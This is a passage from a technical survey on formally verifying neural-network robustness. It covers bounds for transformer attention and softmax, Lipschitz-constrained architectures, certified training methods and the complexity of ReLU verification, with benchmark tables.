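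The feed-forward layer contains GELU or a gated layer and adds no new difficulty for verification, but its output feeds the next block's queries and keys. If the uncertainty in both is overestimated by a factor of three, the product of the two uncertainties in the attention score is overestimated by a factor of nine, and softmax then exponentiates the score. In a four-block model at ε = 0.005, carrying polynomial bounds from block to block certified 12.5% of the attention patterns in the third block and none in the fourth. Attacks had failed on 95% of the patterns in the third block and 80% in the fourth.

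### Changing an embedding is not changing a word

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Most transformer verifiers let these numbers vary within a small box or ball. Such small variations are realistic for the pixel values of an image but not for words.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* measured the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny. The two closest tokens differ by 0.030 in at least one coordinate, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is 0.106. The largest radius at which the paper certifies the model's output is 0.002. A box of that size around a token contains no other token, so the result covers only small numerical changes made directly to the embeddings, not any change of wording.

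One remedy is to use a larger set that contains real alternative words. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses the smallest box that contains a word and up to eight near-synonyms. The box also contains many points that correspond to no word, and the proof has to cover those too. Without special training, none of the paper's models could be certified on any document this way.

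*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* instead encloses five paraphrases of a sentence in a set up to 3,500 times as wide as the small box. Both heads in BERT-tiny's first block passed every test on the small box. But on three sets of paraphrases, one head provably kept its main target for 43% to 57% of tokens, and the other for 0% to 57%.

### Better planes for the products

Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first robustness verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). They bounded each product with one McCormick plane above and one below, always choosing the two that touch the surface along the same side. Each pair of planes takes constant time to compute, which matters because a transformer has so many products. They split softmax into exponentials, a reciprocal and another product. They carried the bounds forward through attention and kept CROWN's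 backward pass for the other layers.

Every product has a second plane on each side, and Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both. Suppose q and k lie between 0 and 1. Then qk is at most q and also at most k. The smaller of the two is a better bound than either, but it isn't linear. Their method, BuFFeT, rewrites it as

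min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k)

and replaces the ReLU with its familiar lower line, α(q − k). This gives the upper bound (1 − α)q + αk, where any α between 0 and 1 is valid. The 2020 method is the case α = 0.

A mixture of the two planes can give a tighter bound than either plane alone when later terms cancel. For example, the true maximum of qk − (q + k)/2 for q and k in [0, 1] is 0. Either plane alone gives an upper bound of ½, while an equal mixture (α = ½) gives exactly 0.

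One version of BuFFeT tunes every α by gradient ascent. The other chooses α with CROWN's rule, which compares how far the ReLU's input can go above and below zero. The paper's formula for this range always makes the two distances equal, because each is the width of q's interval times the width of k's, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between the planes. Any gains from this version must come from something else, unless the software computes a tighter range than the formula does.

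Liu and colleagues tested ten models that classify movie and restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Eight were standard transformers with one to six layers, and two were copies of TinyBERT, which has four layers. In 140 tasks per model, they changed one word's embedding at a time and searched for the largest radius they could prove. With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the 2020 method. In the best cases, the tuned version proved radii 3.6 times as large with six layers and about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. On the six-layer movie-review model, tuning took an average of 974 seconds per task, compared with 11 for the 2020 method.

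A smaller test compared the proven margins on a three-layer model at a fixed radius. Tuning α improved the margins by 0.46% on average. Replacing the softmax bounds with those from *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu et al., 2023) improved them by 1.18%, and doing both improved them by 1.61%. The gain therefore depends heavily on the depth of the model and the measure used.

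It's also unclear how much of this is new. GenBaB already tunes weighted averages of McCormick planes, and Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT only with the 2020 method and the softmax bounds. Their eight standard models normalize without dividing by the standard deviation, which removes one of the hardest steps.

### Optimizing over softmax exactly

Most verifiers first enclose softmax in a simpler set and then work out what that set implies for the output. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, skip the enclosure. Given a range for each score and a fixed coefficient c_j for each token, they find the exact minimum of

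c_1·a_1 + … + c_K·a_K,

where the a_j are the softmax weights.

If y_j is the exponential of score j, the expression becomes (c_1·y_1 + … + c_K·y_K)/(y_1 + … + y_K). When only one y_j varies, this fraction increases, decreases or stays constant over the whole range, so it has a minimum at an endpoint. Repeating the argument for each token shows that the fraction reaches its overall minimum at a corner of the box.

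A box with K scores has 2^K corners, but only K + 1 of them need to be checked to minimize a weighted average. The average is smallest when the tokens with small coefficients get as much weight as possible and the rest get as little as possible. Once the coefficients are sorted, each candidate corner corresponds to a different cutoff between the two groups. For an image cut into 49 patches, this leaves 50 candidates instead of about 6 × 10^14.

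In the three-token example, let the scores lie between −1 and 1 and the coefficients be 0, 1 and 2. Bounding each weight separately gives a lower bound of 0.19. Adding the constraint that the weights sum to 1 raises it to 0.28. The exact minimum is 0.32, the smallest of the four candidates (1, 0.32, 0.60 and 1).

No sound method that uses only the score ranges and the coefficients can do better. In a real network the values are uncertain too, so the verifier replaces each coefficient with a lower bound, which is valid because softmax weights are never negative.

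The table compares plain CROWN with a verifier that uses the exact softmax step. The first three rows give the percentage of correctly classified images that each method proved robust. The last two rows give the percentage of all images, and in those rows the exact-softmax verifier takes the better of the two bounds for each wrong class.

| Images and model | ε | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
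| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with a feed-forward layer | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in gray, with a feed-forward layer | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The gains are large for two digits and modest elsewhere. The Fashion-MNIST model classified 70.8% of the images correctly and the CIFAR-10 model only 34.6%, so most correct classifications remained unproven.

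Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared their verifier with stronger ones on small attention blocks. In one setting with 24 problems, their verifier proved 50% and needed 0.04 seconds, while α-CROWN proved 25% and branch and bound proved 29% with 600 seconds per problem. On a block with a residual connection at ε = 0.03, however, α-CROWN proved more (41% against 34%) because it can tune its lines through the whole network.

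All of these models have a single block and no layer normalization. In tests on tiny examples, most of the remaining error came from the bounds on the values and from the layers after attention. The softmax step takes 0.0002 seconds per image in a full block, while computing the ranges and coefficients it needs takes about one second.

### Polynomial zonotopes and GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) addresses the query–key product instead. It describes the change to the input with variables between −1 and 1 and writes the numbers inside the network as polynomials in those variables. A set described this way is called a polynomial zonotope. The product of two polynomials is also a polynomial, so the verifier can multiply queries and keys exactly. In the example with xy − xy, the terms cancel when the verifier collects them. A constrained polynomial zonotope also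 includes equations, such as the one that makes the attention weights sum to 1. But every product multiplies the number of terms, so the verifier has to merge the smaller ones into an error term.

Most of the paper's results concern what attention heads do, not what the model outputs. The main property is that the token a head attends to most stays the same. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the verifier can ignore it and only has to show that every other token's score minus the top token's stays negative.

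If no normalization comes before the attention layer, this difference is a quadratic function of the input variables t_1, …, t_n:

c + g·t + tᵀHt.

Bounding every term separately gives the upper limit

c + Σ|g_i| + Σ max(0, H_ii) + 2·Σ|H_ij|,

where the last sum runs over pairs i < j. This is crude, but it comes after the cancellation. On the first block of a small model of width 16, the method certified exactly the share of cases that attacks had failed to break, at all six radii. At ε = 0.02 this was 68.8%, twice CROWN's 33.8%.

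GPT-2 normalizes before attention, so its attention scores are not polynomials in the input, and the verifier needs an error term even in the first block. These tests used eight-token inputs, and the table gives percentages of the tested cases.

| Model and property | ε | Certified | Attacks failed | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention in block 1 | 0.001 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 43.5 |
| GPT-2 small, attention in block 2 | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 | 0.2 |
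| GPT-2 small, attention in block 3 | 0.001 | 27.1 | 62.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 medium, attention in block 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 90.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-2 small, next token | 0.001 | 92 | 96 | not tested |
| GPT-2 small, next token | 0.002 | 40 | 90 | not tested |

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 medium has 355 million. The 41.1% for the medium model comes from three inputs, which took about 2,700 seconds each. It covers attention in the second of 24 blocks, not the model's answers. Doubling the radius cut that figure to 13.5%. The third-block result for the small model comes from one input. The next-token results cover all 12 blocks and 50 inputs per radius.

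CROWN did worse on GPT-2 than an interval method, which certified 52.3% in the first block and 26.9% in the second. The interval method multiplied the query and key matrices together before computing any bounds, so it kept the cancellation among the 64 products in each attention score, while CROWN bounded the products separately.

### What "certified" means beyond the first block

To reach later blocks, the paper doesn't carry its polynomials through one block after another. It approximates all the earlier blocks at once by their derivative J at the original input x0:

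f(x0 + δ) = f(x0) + Jδ + error.

In the four-block model, this raised the certified share in the third block from 12.5% to 95%.

For a proof, the error term must be at least as large as the true error everywhere in the input set. A valid bound is ε times the largest amount by which the derivative changes within the set, but nobody has a tight way to compute that maximum for a transformer. The software instead estimates it by evaluating the derivative at 30 points, taking the largest change it finds and multiplying it by a safety factor. This factor is 1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for the next-token results for GPT-2. The GPT-2 results also rely on a second estimate, from 20 sampled points, to rule out the roughly 50,000 less likely tokens.

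An earlier version used a factor of 1.5 for GPT-2 as well, and attacks broke two certified predictions. With a factor of 2, attacks found no false certificate among 450 combinations of input and radius on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. The change also lowered the certified share at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Calibrating an estimate this way is sensible, but the researchers chose the factor to fit the attacks they ran, so it may be too small for inputs those attacks missed.

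The paper argues that its method stays sound because a closed-form bound on the error also exists and is always larger than the estimate. This does not establish soundness, because an estimate below a valid upper bound can still be below the true error. In one case on the four-block model, the closed-form bound is 125 and the estimate, including the safety factor, is 0.06. Using 125 instead of the estimate would be sound, but the method probably could not certify anything with an error that large.

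A more direct reason for doubt comes from another property, that a head keeps at least a fifth of its attention on a chosen token. In the first block of GPT-2 small at ε = 0.005, the paper reports certifying this in 85.4% of 480 cases, while attacks failed in only 44.8%. If both figures describe the same cases, almost 200 certificates are false. The paper says the attacks found changes that random sampling had missed, but that would make the certificates wrong. The sampled derivative isn't used in the first block, so it can't be the cause.

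The multi-block results therefore assume that the derivative never changes by much more than it did at the sampled points. They are better evidence than a failed attack alone, since they combine an estimate of the whole set with a search for exceptions. But they are still estimates rather than proofs, like SobolBox's answers in VNN-COMP.

### The competition's vision transformers

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have about 70,000 parameters, roughly 1/5,000 as many as GPT-2 medium. They use batch normalization instead of layer normalization. Batch normalization divides by a standard deviation fixed at the end of training, so it is a linear step in the trained network, and a verifier can handle it exactly.

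A proof on this benchmark covers the classifier's final answer for every image in the box and doesn't rely on sampled estimates. The two results establish different kinds of claims, so the gap between 70,000 and 355 million parameters doesn't measure recent progress.

### A recurrence instead of attention

Attention compares tokens with one another, so the work of verifying it grows with the length of the text. Recurrent models such as Mamba read one token at a time and update a state of fixed size. In the models that Xie and Alanwar studied most closely, each number in the state follows

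h_t = a_t·h_(t−1) + u_t,

where a_t lies between 0 and 1 and, like u_t, depends on the last few inputs to the layer.

Interval bounds suit this update rule unusually well. If a_t is always 0.9 and each token adds 0.01 of uncertainty, the uncertainty in h approaches 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 but never exceeds it, however long the text is. Xie and Alanwar prove that, once the verifier has ranges for a_t and u_t, repeating the update adds no further looseness to the bounds.

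This fails if the update rotates the state. Consider

(h1, h2) → 0.6·(h1 + h2, h2 − h1).

Each step shortens the vector (h1, h2) by 15% but makes the smallest box that interval arithmetic can use 20% wider. After 100 steps, the box is about 80 million times its original width. Disks don't have this problem, because a rotated disk is still a disk.

Xie and Alanwar trained two-layer models of width 64 on movie reviews and divided the margin lost in the interval bounds by the loss that a very small perturbation could actually cause. For the ten models without rotation, this ratio was already between about 500 and 178,000 with 256 tokens of preceding text, and it hardly changed between 256 and 4,096 tokens. The recurrence keeps the error from growing with the length of the text but does not reduce the error within each step. Training with interval bounds lowered the ratio to about 2.

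They also proved properties for texts of unlimited length. One small model, a simplified gated recurrent network, classified 83.7% of reviews correctly. For 72.2% of reviews, no substitution of near-synonyms could change the model's answer, no matter how many copies of a given passage came before the review. They could not prove any such property when the preceding text could be any sequence built from eight chosen tokens.

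This robustness comes partly from the model's short memory, which the researchers imposed to get these proofs. After 4,096 further words, the model held no detectable trace of the review. Such a model is easy to protect against earlier text but of little use for long documents. The study included no transformers, so it doesn't show whether a recurrent model would be easier to verify than a transformer of equal ability.

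### Replacing only softmax

Another option is to keep attention but change how it computes the weights. Polynomial attention removes softmax entirely, at the price of rising degree. Sparsemax keeps weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1, but it is piecewise linear. With two tokens, the first weight is

(1 + s1 − s2)/2,

cut off at 0 and 1. A verifier can then treat the weights much as it treats ReLU neurons.

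In 2023, Liao, Cheng and colleagues formulated the verification of sparsemax transformers as an exact optimization problem. Some of its constraints are still quadratic, because attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values whether it uses softmax or sparsemax. Liu and colleagues describe the approach as exact but less scalable than linear bounds.

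## Networks designed to be easy to certify

The methods described so far start with a trained network and search for a proof. A developer can instead choose layers or training that make a proof easy to find. The shortest such proof needs only the network's scores and a bound on its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs.

### A proof from one run of the network

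Let L be a valid bound on this factor for ordinary (ℓ2) distance. If the input moves by at most ε, the list of scores moves by at most Lε. Write d_y for the change in the correct class's score and d_i for the change in some wrong class's score. The margin between them shrinks by d_i − d_y. Since d_i² + d_y² is at most (Lε)², this loss is at most √2·Lε, which happens when one score rises by Lε/√2 and the other falls by the same amount. So the answer can't change as long as

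ε < margin/(√2·L).

Suppose the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4, a margin of 0.7. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, the answer is safe within a radius of 0.7/1.414 = 0.495, or about 126/255. With L = 10, the radius is a tenth of that. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the certificate takes a single run of the network, because the margin is already in the output.

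The easiest way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. A weight matrix's constant is its spectral norm, and ReLU's is 1. In the two-neuron network, the hidden weights and the output weights both have spectral norm √2, so L is at most 2. The output is 0 at the center, so it can't exceed 2 on the disc of radius 1. This bound equals the exact maximum, while CROWN's bound was 2.414. Even on the box, whose corners are √2 from the center, this method gives a bound of 2.83, compared with CROWN's 3.

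The example works so well because its first matrix, unlike trained matrices, stretches every direction equally. Suppose one layer multiplies x1 by 10 and x2 by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 100. Such errors multiply with depth. On the ordinary networks in the SDP-CROWN tests, multiplying the constants verified nothing.

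Many ordinary networks really are this sensitive, so a better estimate of L would not make them easy to certify. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56, a common image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 picture, and it falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same picture, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

### Layers that preserve distance

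An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves all distances. A stack of such layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1. These layers are hard to train because an ordinary gradient step makes the matrix non-orthogonal.

One remedy adds a penalty on the size of WᵀW − I, but this keeps the matrix only roughly orthogonal. Another computes W from unrestricted parameters θ with a formula such as

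W = exp(θ − θᵀ),

which is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions θ − θᵀ contains a single free number a, and W is the rotation by the angle a, so training can change a however it likes. It is also possible to alter the training step itself, so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix directly to another.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) took this last approach and trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Each step multiplies W by the exponential of a matrix with small entries, so a few terms of the power series approximate the exponential well. The program replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the data.

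Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image without blending pixels, though it may also flip the sign of every pixel. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

These certificates can also be unsound, because the formula divides by L and an underestimate of L produces false proofs. Programs that estimate spectral norms with the power method, such as VPN, run this risk. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one well-known certifier uncovered exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the certifier approved 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although counterexamples existed within that radius. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, so the validity of its constant depends on rounding throughout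 training.

### Sorting instead of ReLU

ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it often reduces it to zero because it maps all negative numbers to zero. This is a problem when every layer's Lipschitz constant is limited to 1. The margin should grow as fast as that limit allows when the input moves away from the decision boundary, and any layer that flattens the function slows this growth.

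The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. ReLU can produce it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the weights of the two layers, (1, −1) and (1, 1), both have length √2. If each is limited to length 1, scaling them down to fit leaves |x|/2. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) showed that no plain stack of ReLU layers can produce |x| under this limit.

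GroupSort replaces the usual nonlinearity by dividing a layer's numbers into groups and sorting each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. For example, a network with MaxMin can compute |x| using two weight vectors of length 1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin puts the larger number first, giving (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 return |x|.

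ReLU works too if the layer has a residual connection. For a single number,

x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|,

which again has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that ReLU networks built from residual layers with constant 1 can approximate any function with constant 1 and a single output on a bounded region.

The choice among activation functions that preserve the gradient makes little difference. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three-quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. In a CIFAR-10 test at a radius of 36/255, 73.2% of images were verified with this activation and 72.7% with MaxMin. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) found a simple N-shaped function that MaxMin networks failed to learn. Networks with a new activation function of that shape could learn it, but on image classification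 they were only slightly better than MaxMin networks in seven of nine settings.

Other families fit this approach less well. GELU's slope reaches 1.129, so a designer has to scale it down, and polynomial and bilinear layers have no global Lipschitz constant.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A Lipschitz constant of 1 guarantees a certificate, but the margins can be too small for it to be useful. Training therefore has to reward margins above √2·ε, which is about 0.2 for a radius ε of 36/255. Brau and colleagues note that training more strongly for large radii lowers ordinary accuracy.

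The table, from Hu and colleagues, compares LipNeXt with two earlier designs, AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025). All figures except the parameter counts are percentages on CIFAR-10. "Generated data" means that training included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Verified, 36/255 | Verified, 72/255 | Verified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
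| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated data | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated data | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated data, AOL has the highest verified accuracy at the largest radius but the lowest clean accuracy, which shows the trade-off between the two. Extra data raised BRONet's verified accuracy at every radius with no increase in network size.

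On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters classified 57.0% of images correctly and had a verified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. The earlier BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had a verified accuracy of 37.6% at the same radius, or 40.7% with generated data. A second LipNeXt model, trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% of images correctly and had a verified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius, compared with 14.2% for the previous best Lipschitz network in the comparison.

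These proofs cover large networks and full-size datasets, but the radii are small. A radius of 36/255 allows one input value to change by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 0.65 of a level each.

### Networks made of distances

An ℓ2 certificate covers a box of radius 2/255 around a CIFAR-10 image only if it reaches the box's corners, which are about 111/255 from the center. Even the best LipNeXt model would verify fewer than 56% of images this way. A network can instead be designed to limit its sensitivity in the ℓ∞ norm.

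*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the usual neuron with one that measures distance. It stores a list of numbers w and outputs

max(|x1 − w1|, …, |xn − wn|) + b.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between an input and its corresponding weight, plus a bias. With weights (0, 0) and bias 0, for example, the input (0.3, −0.8) gives 0.8. If each input changes by at most ε, each absolute difference changes by at most ε, and so does the largest. The same holds for every later layer, so no score changes by more than ε, however deep the network is. The gap between two scores can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, and the prediction cannot change if the highest score leads the second highest by more than 2ε. These networks need no orthogonal weight matrices and no separate activation function.

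L-infinity distance nets are harder to train because the maximum in each neuron depends on only one input at a time, so the gradient is zero for the others. The usual workaround, described in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021), is to train with a smoother distance that depends on every input.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to avoid standard Lipschitz networks, which apply an activation function to each neuron separately. For functions that depend only on how many of d inputs are "on", such as a majority vote, there are small datasets on which the radius these networks can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The paper also finds distance networks more expressive than MaxMin networks with suitably limited weights, and it introduces SortNet, which sorts the distances and takes a weighted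 sum of them instead of using only the largest.

### Training ReLU networks to be verifiable

Certified training keeps the ordinary architecture and changes the loss. For every training image, the program propagates intervals through the network, computes the worst margins those intervals allow, and adjusts the weights to improve them. This takes little more computation than normal training and makes the network easier to verify. Because interval bounds don't account for cancellation between neurons, the training penalizes weights that rely on it and rules out some useful networks, which is one plausible reason for the lost accuracy.

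Training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks than training with looser ones. *CTBENCH* (2024) lists the explanations researchers have offered: the loss from tighter relaxations is less smooth, has jumps, and is very sensitive to small changes in the weights. These properties make it harder to minimize by gradient descent than the loss from loose interval bounds.

The newer methods mix interval bounds with attacks. SABR runs a short attack, then propagates a smaller box around the point it finds. MTL-IBP adds a weighted interval loss to the loss on attacked images. Neither training loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but certification is still sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

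*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains a "teacher" network on attacked images, then trains a second network of the same architecture to match the teacher's outputs under attack while keeping its own interval bounds tight. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) instead retunes the older methods, using 300 trials for each method and benchmark.

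The table gives clean and verified accuracy for boxes, in percent. The first three rows are retuned results, and the last two are from Melis and colleagues. Where the retuning study lists several settings, the table uses the one with the highest verified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only (2018) | 69.2 and 56.0 | 51.0 and 35.4 | 32.1 and 21.6 |
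| SABR | 80.2 and 64.4 | 54.9 and 35.0 | 40.6 and 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 and 64.5 | 54.2 and 35.3 | 39.8 and 30.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 and 65.1 | 53.7 and 35.8 | 40.1 and 28.2 |
| SortNet | 67.7 and 56.9 | 54.8 and 40.4 | 25.7 and 18.2 |

At small radii, the mixed losses gained about nine points of verified accuracy over plain intervals on both datasets. At 8/255, the 2018 method matched its successors when carefully tuned, and SortNet did better than all of them. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP verified 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues report as the best method.

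All the retuned figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose settings on the test images, as is common in the field. When they used separate images to choose settings for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

### What verifiability costs

Comparing AD-CERT's networks with their teachers gives the cleanest measure of what is lost by making a network easy to certify, because the two networks in each pair have the same architecture. "Withstood attack" is the share of images on which a strong suite of attacks failed. All figures are percentages.

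| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Withstood attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8 | 33.2 | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

The figure of "about 0" is based on ten images per teacher, none of which α,β-CROWN could verify within 1,000 seconds. The teachers may well be robust on many images, but the verifier could not prove it in that time. Making the networks provable lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 20 points and resistance to attack by 2 to 5 points.

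At 8/255, the verifier certified nearly every image that attacks had failed to break. A faster verifier could therefore raise that network's certified accuracy by less than one point, and any larger gain has to come from training or architecture. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that some of the loss is unavoidable. Where two classes overlap or nearly touch, no classifier can label both correctly and also keep its prediction constant around every image.

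Unlike networks with a known Lipschitz constant, ReLU networks trained this way still need a search by a verifier. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and did not change the ranking of the best settings.

### Fewer unstable neurons

Another approach targets the verifier's running time directly, by leaving it fewer unstable neurons to split. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty for each neuron, based on the bounds l and u on its input:

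−tanh(1 + l·u).

The penalty is close to 1 for bounds of −2 and 2 and close to −1 for bounds of 1 and 3, so training pushes neurons to keep one sign throughout the box. This makes the network closer to linear around each training image.

They also made many of the weights zero. This alone turned some intractable verification problems into solvable ones, and the stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Those speedups were measured with 2018 verifiers. Current ones already handle many unstable neurons with little compute, so the gain may be different today.

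### Does the activation function matter in certified training?

Interval training works with any activation function whose range over an interval is easy to compute. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) replaced ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, in an 18-layer network. The interval losses still prevented a known failure in which a network learns to resist only the weak attack used in training. The experiment measured the network's resistance to attacks, not how often its robustness could be proved.

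*Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction* (2023) trains sigmoid and tanh networks with a different method and reports verified errors below 14% on MNIST and below 66% on CIFAR-10. Neither paper compares the verified accuracy of ReLU and smooth networks trained in otherwise the same way. SortNet's lead at 8/255 is the clearest evidence that the nonlinearity matters, but SortNet changes the whole neuron, not just the activation function.

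### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers can't simply adopt these certificates. Take three tokens that are single numbers, t, 10 and −10, and let the queries, keys and values equal the tokens. The first token's scores are t², 10t and −10t. At t = 0 all three are equal, so the head outputs the plain average, 0. At t = 0.1 the second token gets most of the attention and the output is 5.8. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, moving t by just 0.01 changes the output by 57.5. For tokens R and −R, the slope at t = 0 is

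(1 + 2R²)/3,

which grows without limit. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no global constant. They proposed scores based on the squared distance between tokens, with the same matrix for queries and keys. This has a constant, but the bound they proved gets worse as the text gets longer.

In practice the inputs are bounded, because a language model has a finite list of embeddings, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes. Attention then has a finite Lipschitz constant, but according to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), it grows with the square root of the number of tokens. With 1,024 tokens that is a factor of 32 per layer, which would multiply to about 10^18 over twelve layers, before counting the weights.

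### Transformers with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues changed nearly every part of the transformer to keep the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants small. An ordinary residual connection, x + block(x), can double this product at each block even if the block's own constant is 1, so 24 blocks could multiply it by about 17 million. They replaced the sum with a weighted average of x and block(x). They also divided attention scores by d rather than √d, scaled GELU down so that its maximum slope is 1, removed layer normalization, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

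A small model trained on Shakespeare predicted the text with 60% accuracy while keeping its Lipschitz bound below 2. The table gives the results for a 145-million-parameter model trained on internet text. LipsFormer, an earlier design, replaces the parts of a transformer but doesn't limit the weights during training.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
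| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | none | 10^130 | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |

The last model matched the ordinary transformer after training on four times as much text, but its bound is useless as a certificate and probably far above the true constant. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model exceeded 160, while the ordinary transformer's activations reached 148,480.

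Even the bound of 10 only weakly limits the change in any single score, because it compares root-mean-square averages. If 50,000 scores have a root-mean-square change of 1, one of them could change by as much as 224. Newhouse and colleagues do not report certified accuracy for any of their language models.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by construction for text of any length, but its results are theoretical. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They report one advance for text, in which Abad Rocamora and others bounded each layer's sensitivity to edits instead of to numerical changes in the embeddings. One run of such a classifier certifies how many edits can be made to the text without changing its answer.

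## Worst-case hardness and practical cost compared

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing its layers or its training, but no common activation function guarantees that a proof will be easy to find. Complexity theorists have worked out how hard verification can get for each one.

### Why ReLU verification is NP-complete

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, so doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by at most a fixed factor. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it took hours to find. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

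In verification, a "yes" answer means that a counterexample exists. For a ReLU network, the evidence can be a list giving the sign of every neuron's input and the output condition that fails. Linear programming then checks in polynomial time whether some input matches the list. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, uses this list because a proof based on the counterexample itself would also have to show that it can be written with short numbers. The complementary problem, proving that a property holds by showing that no counterexample exists, is co-NP-complete.

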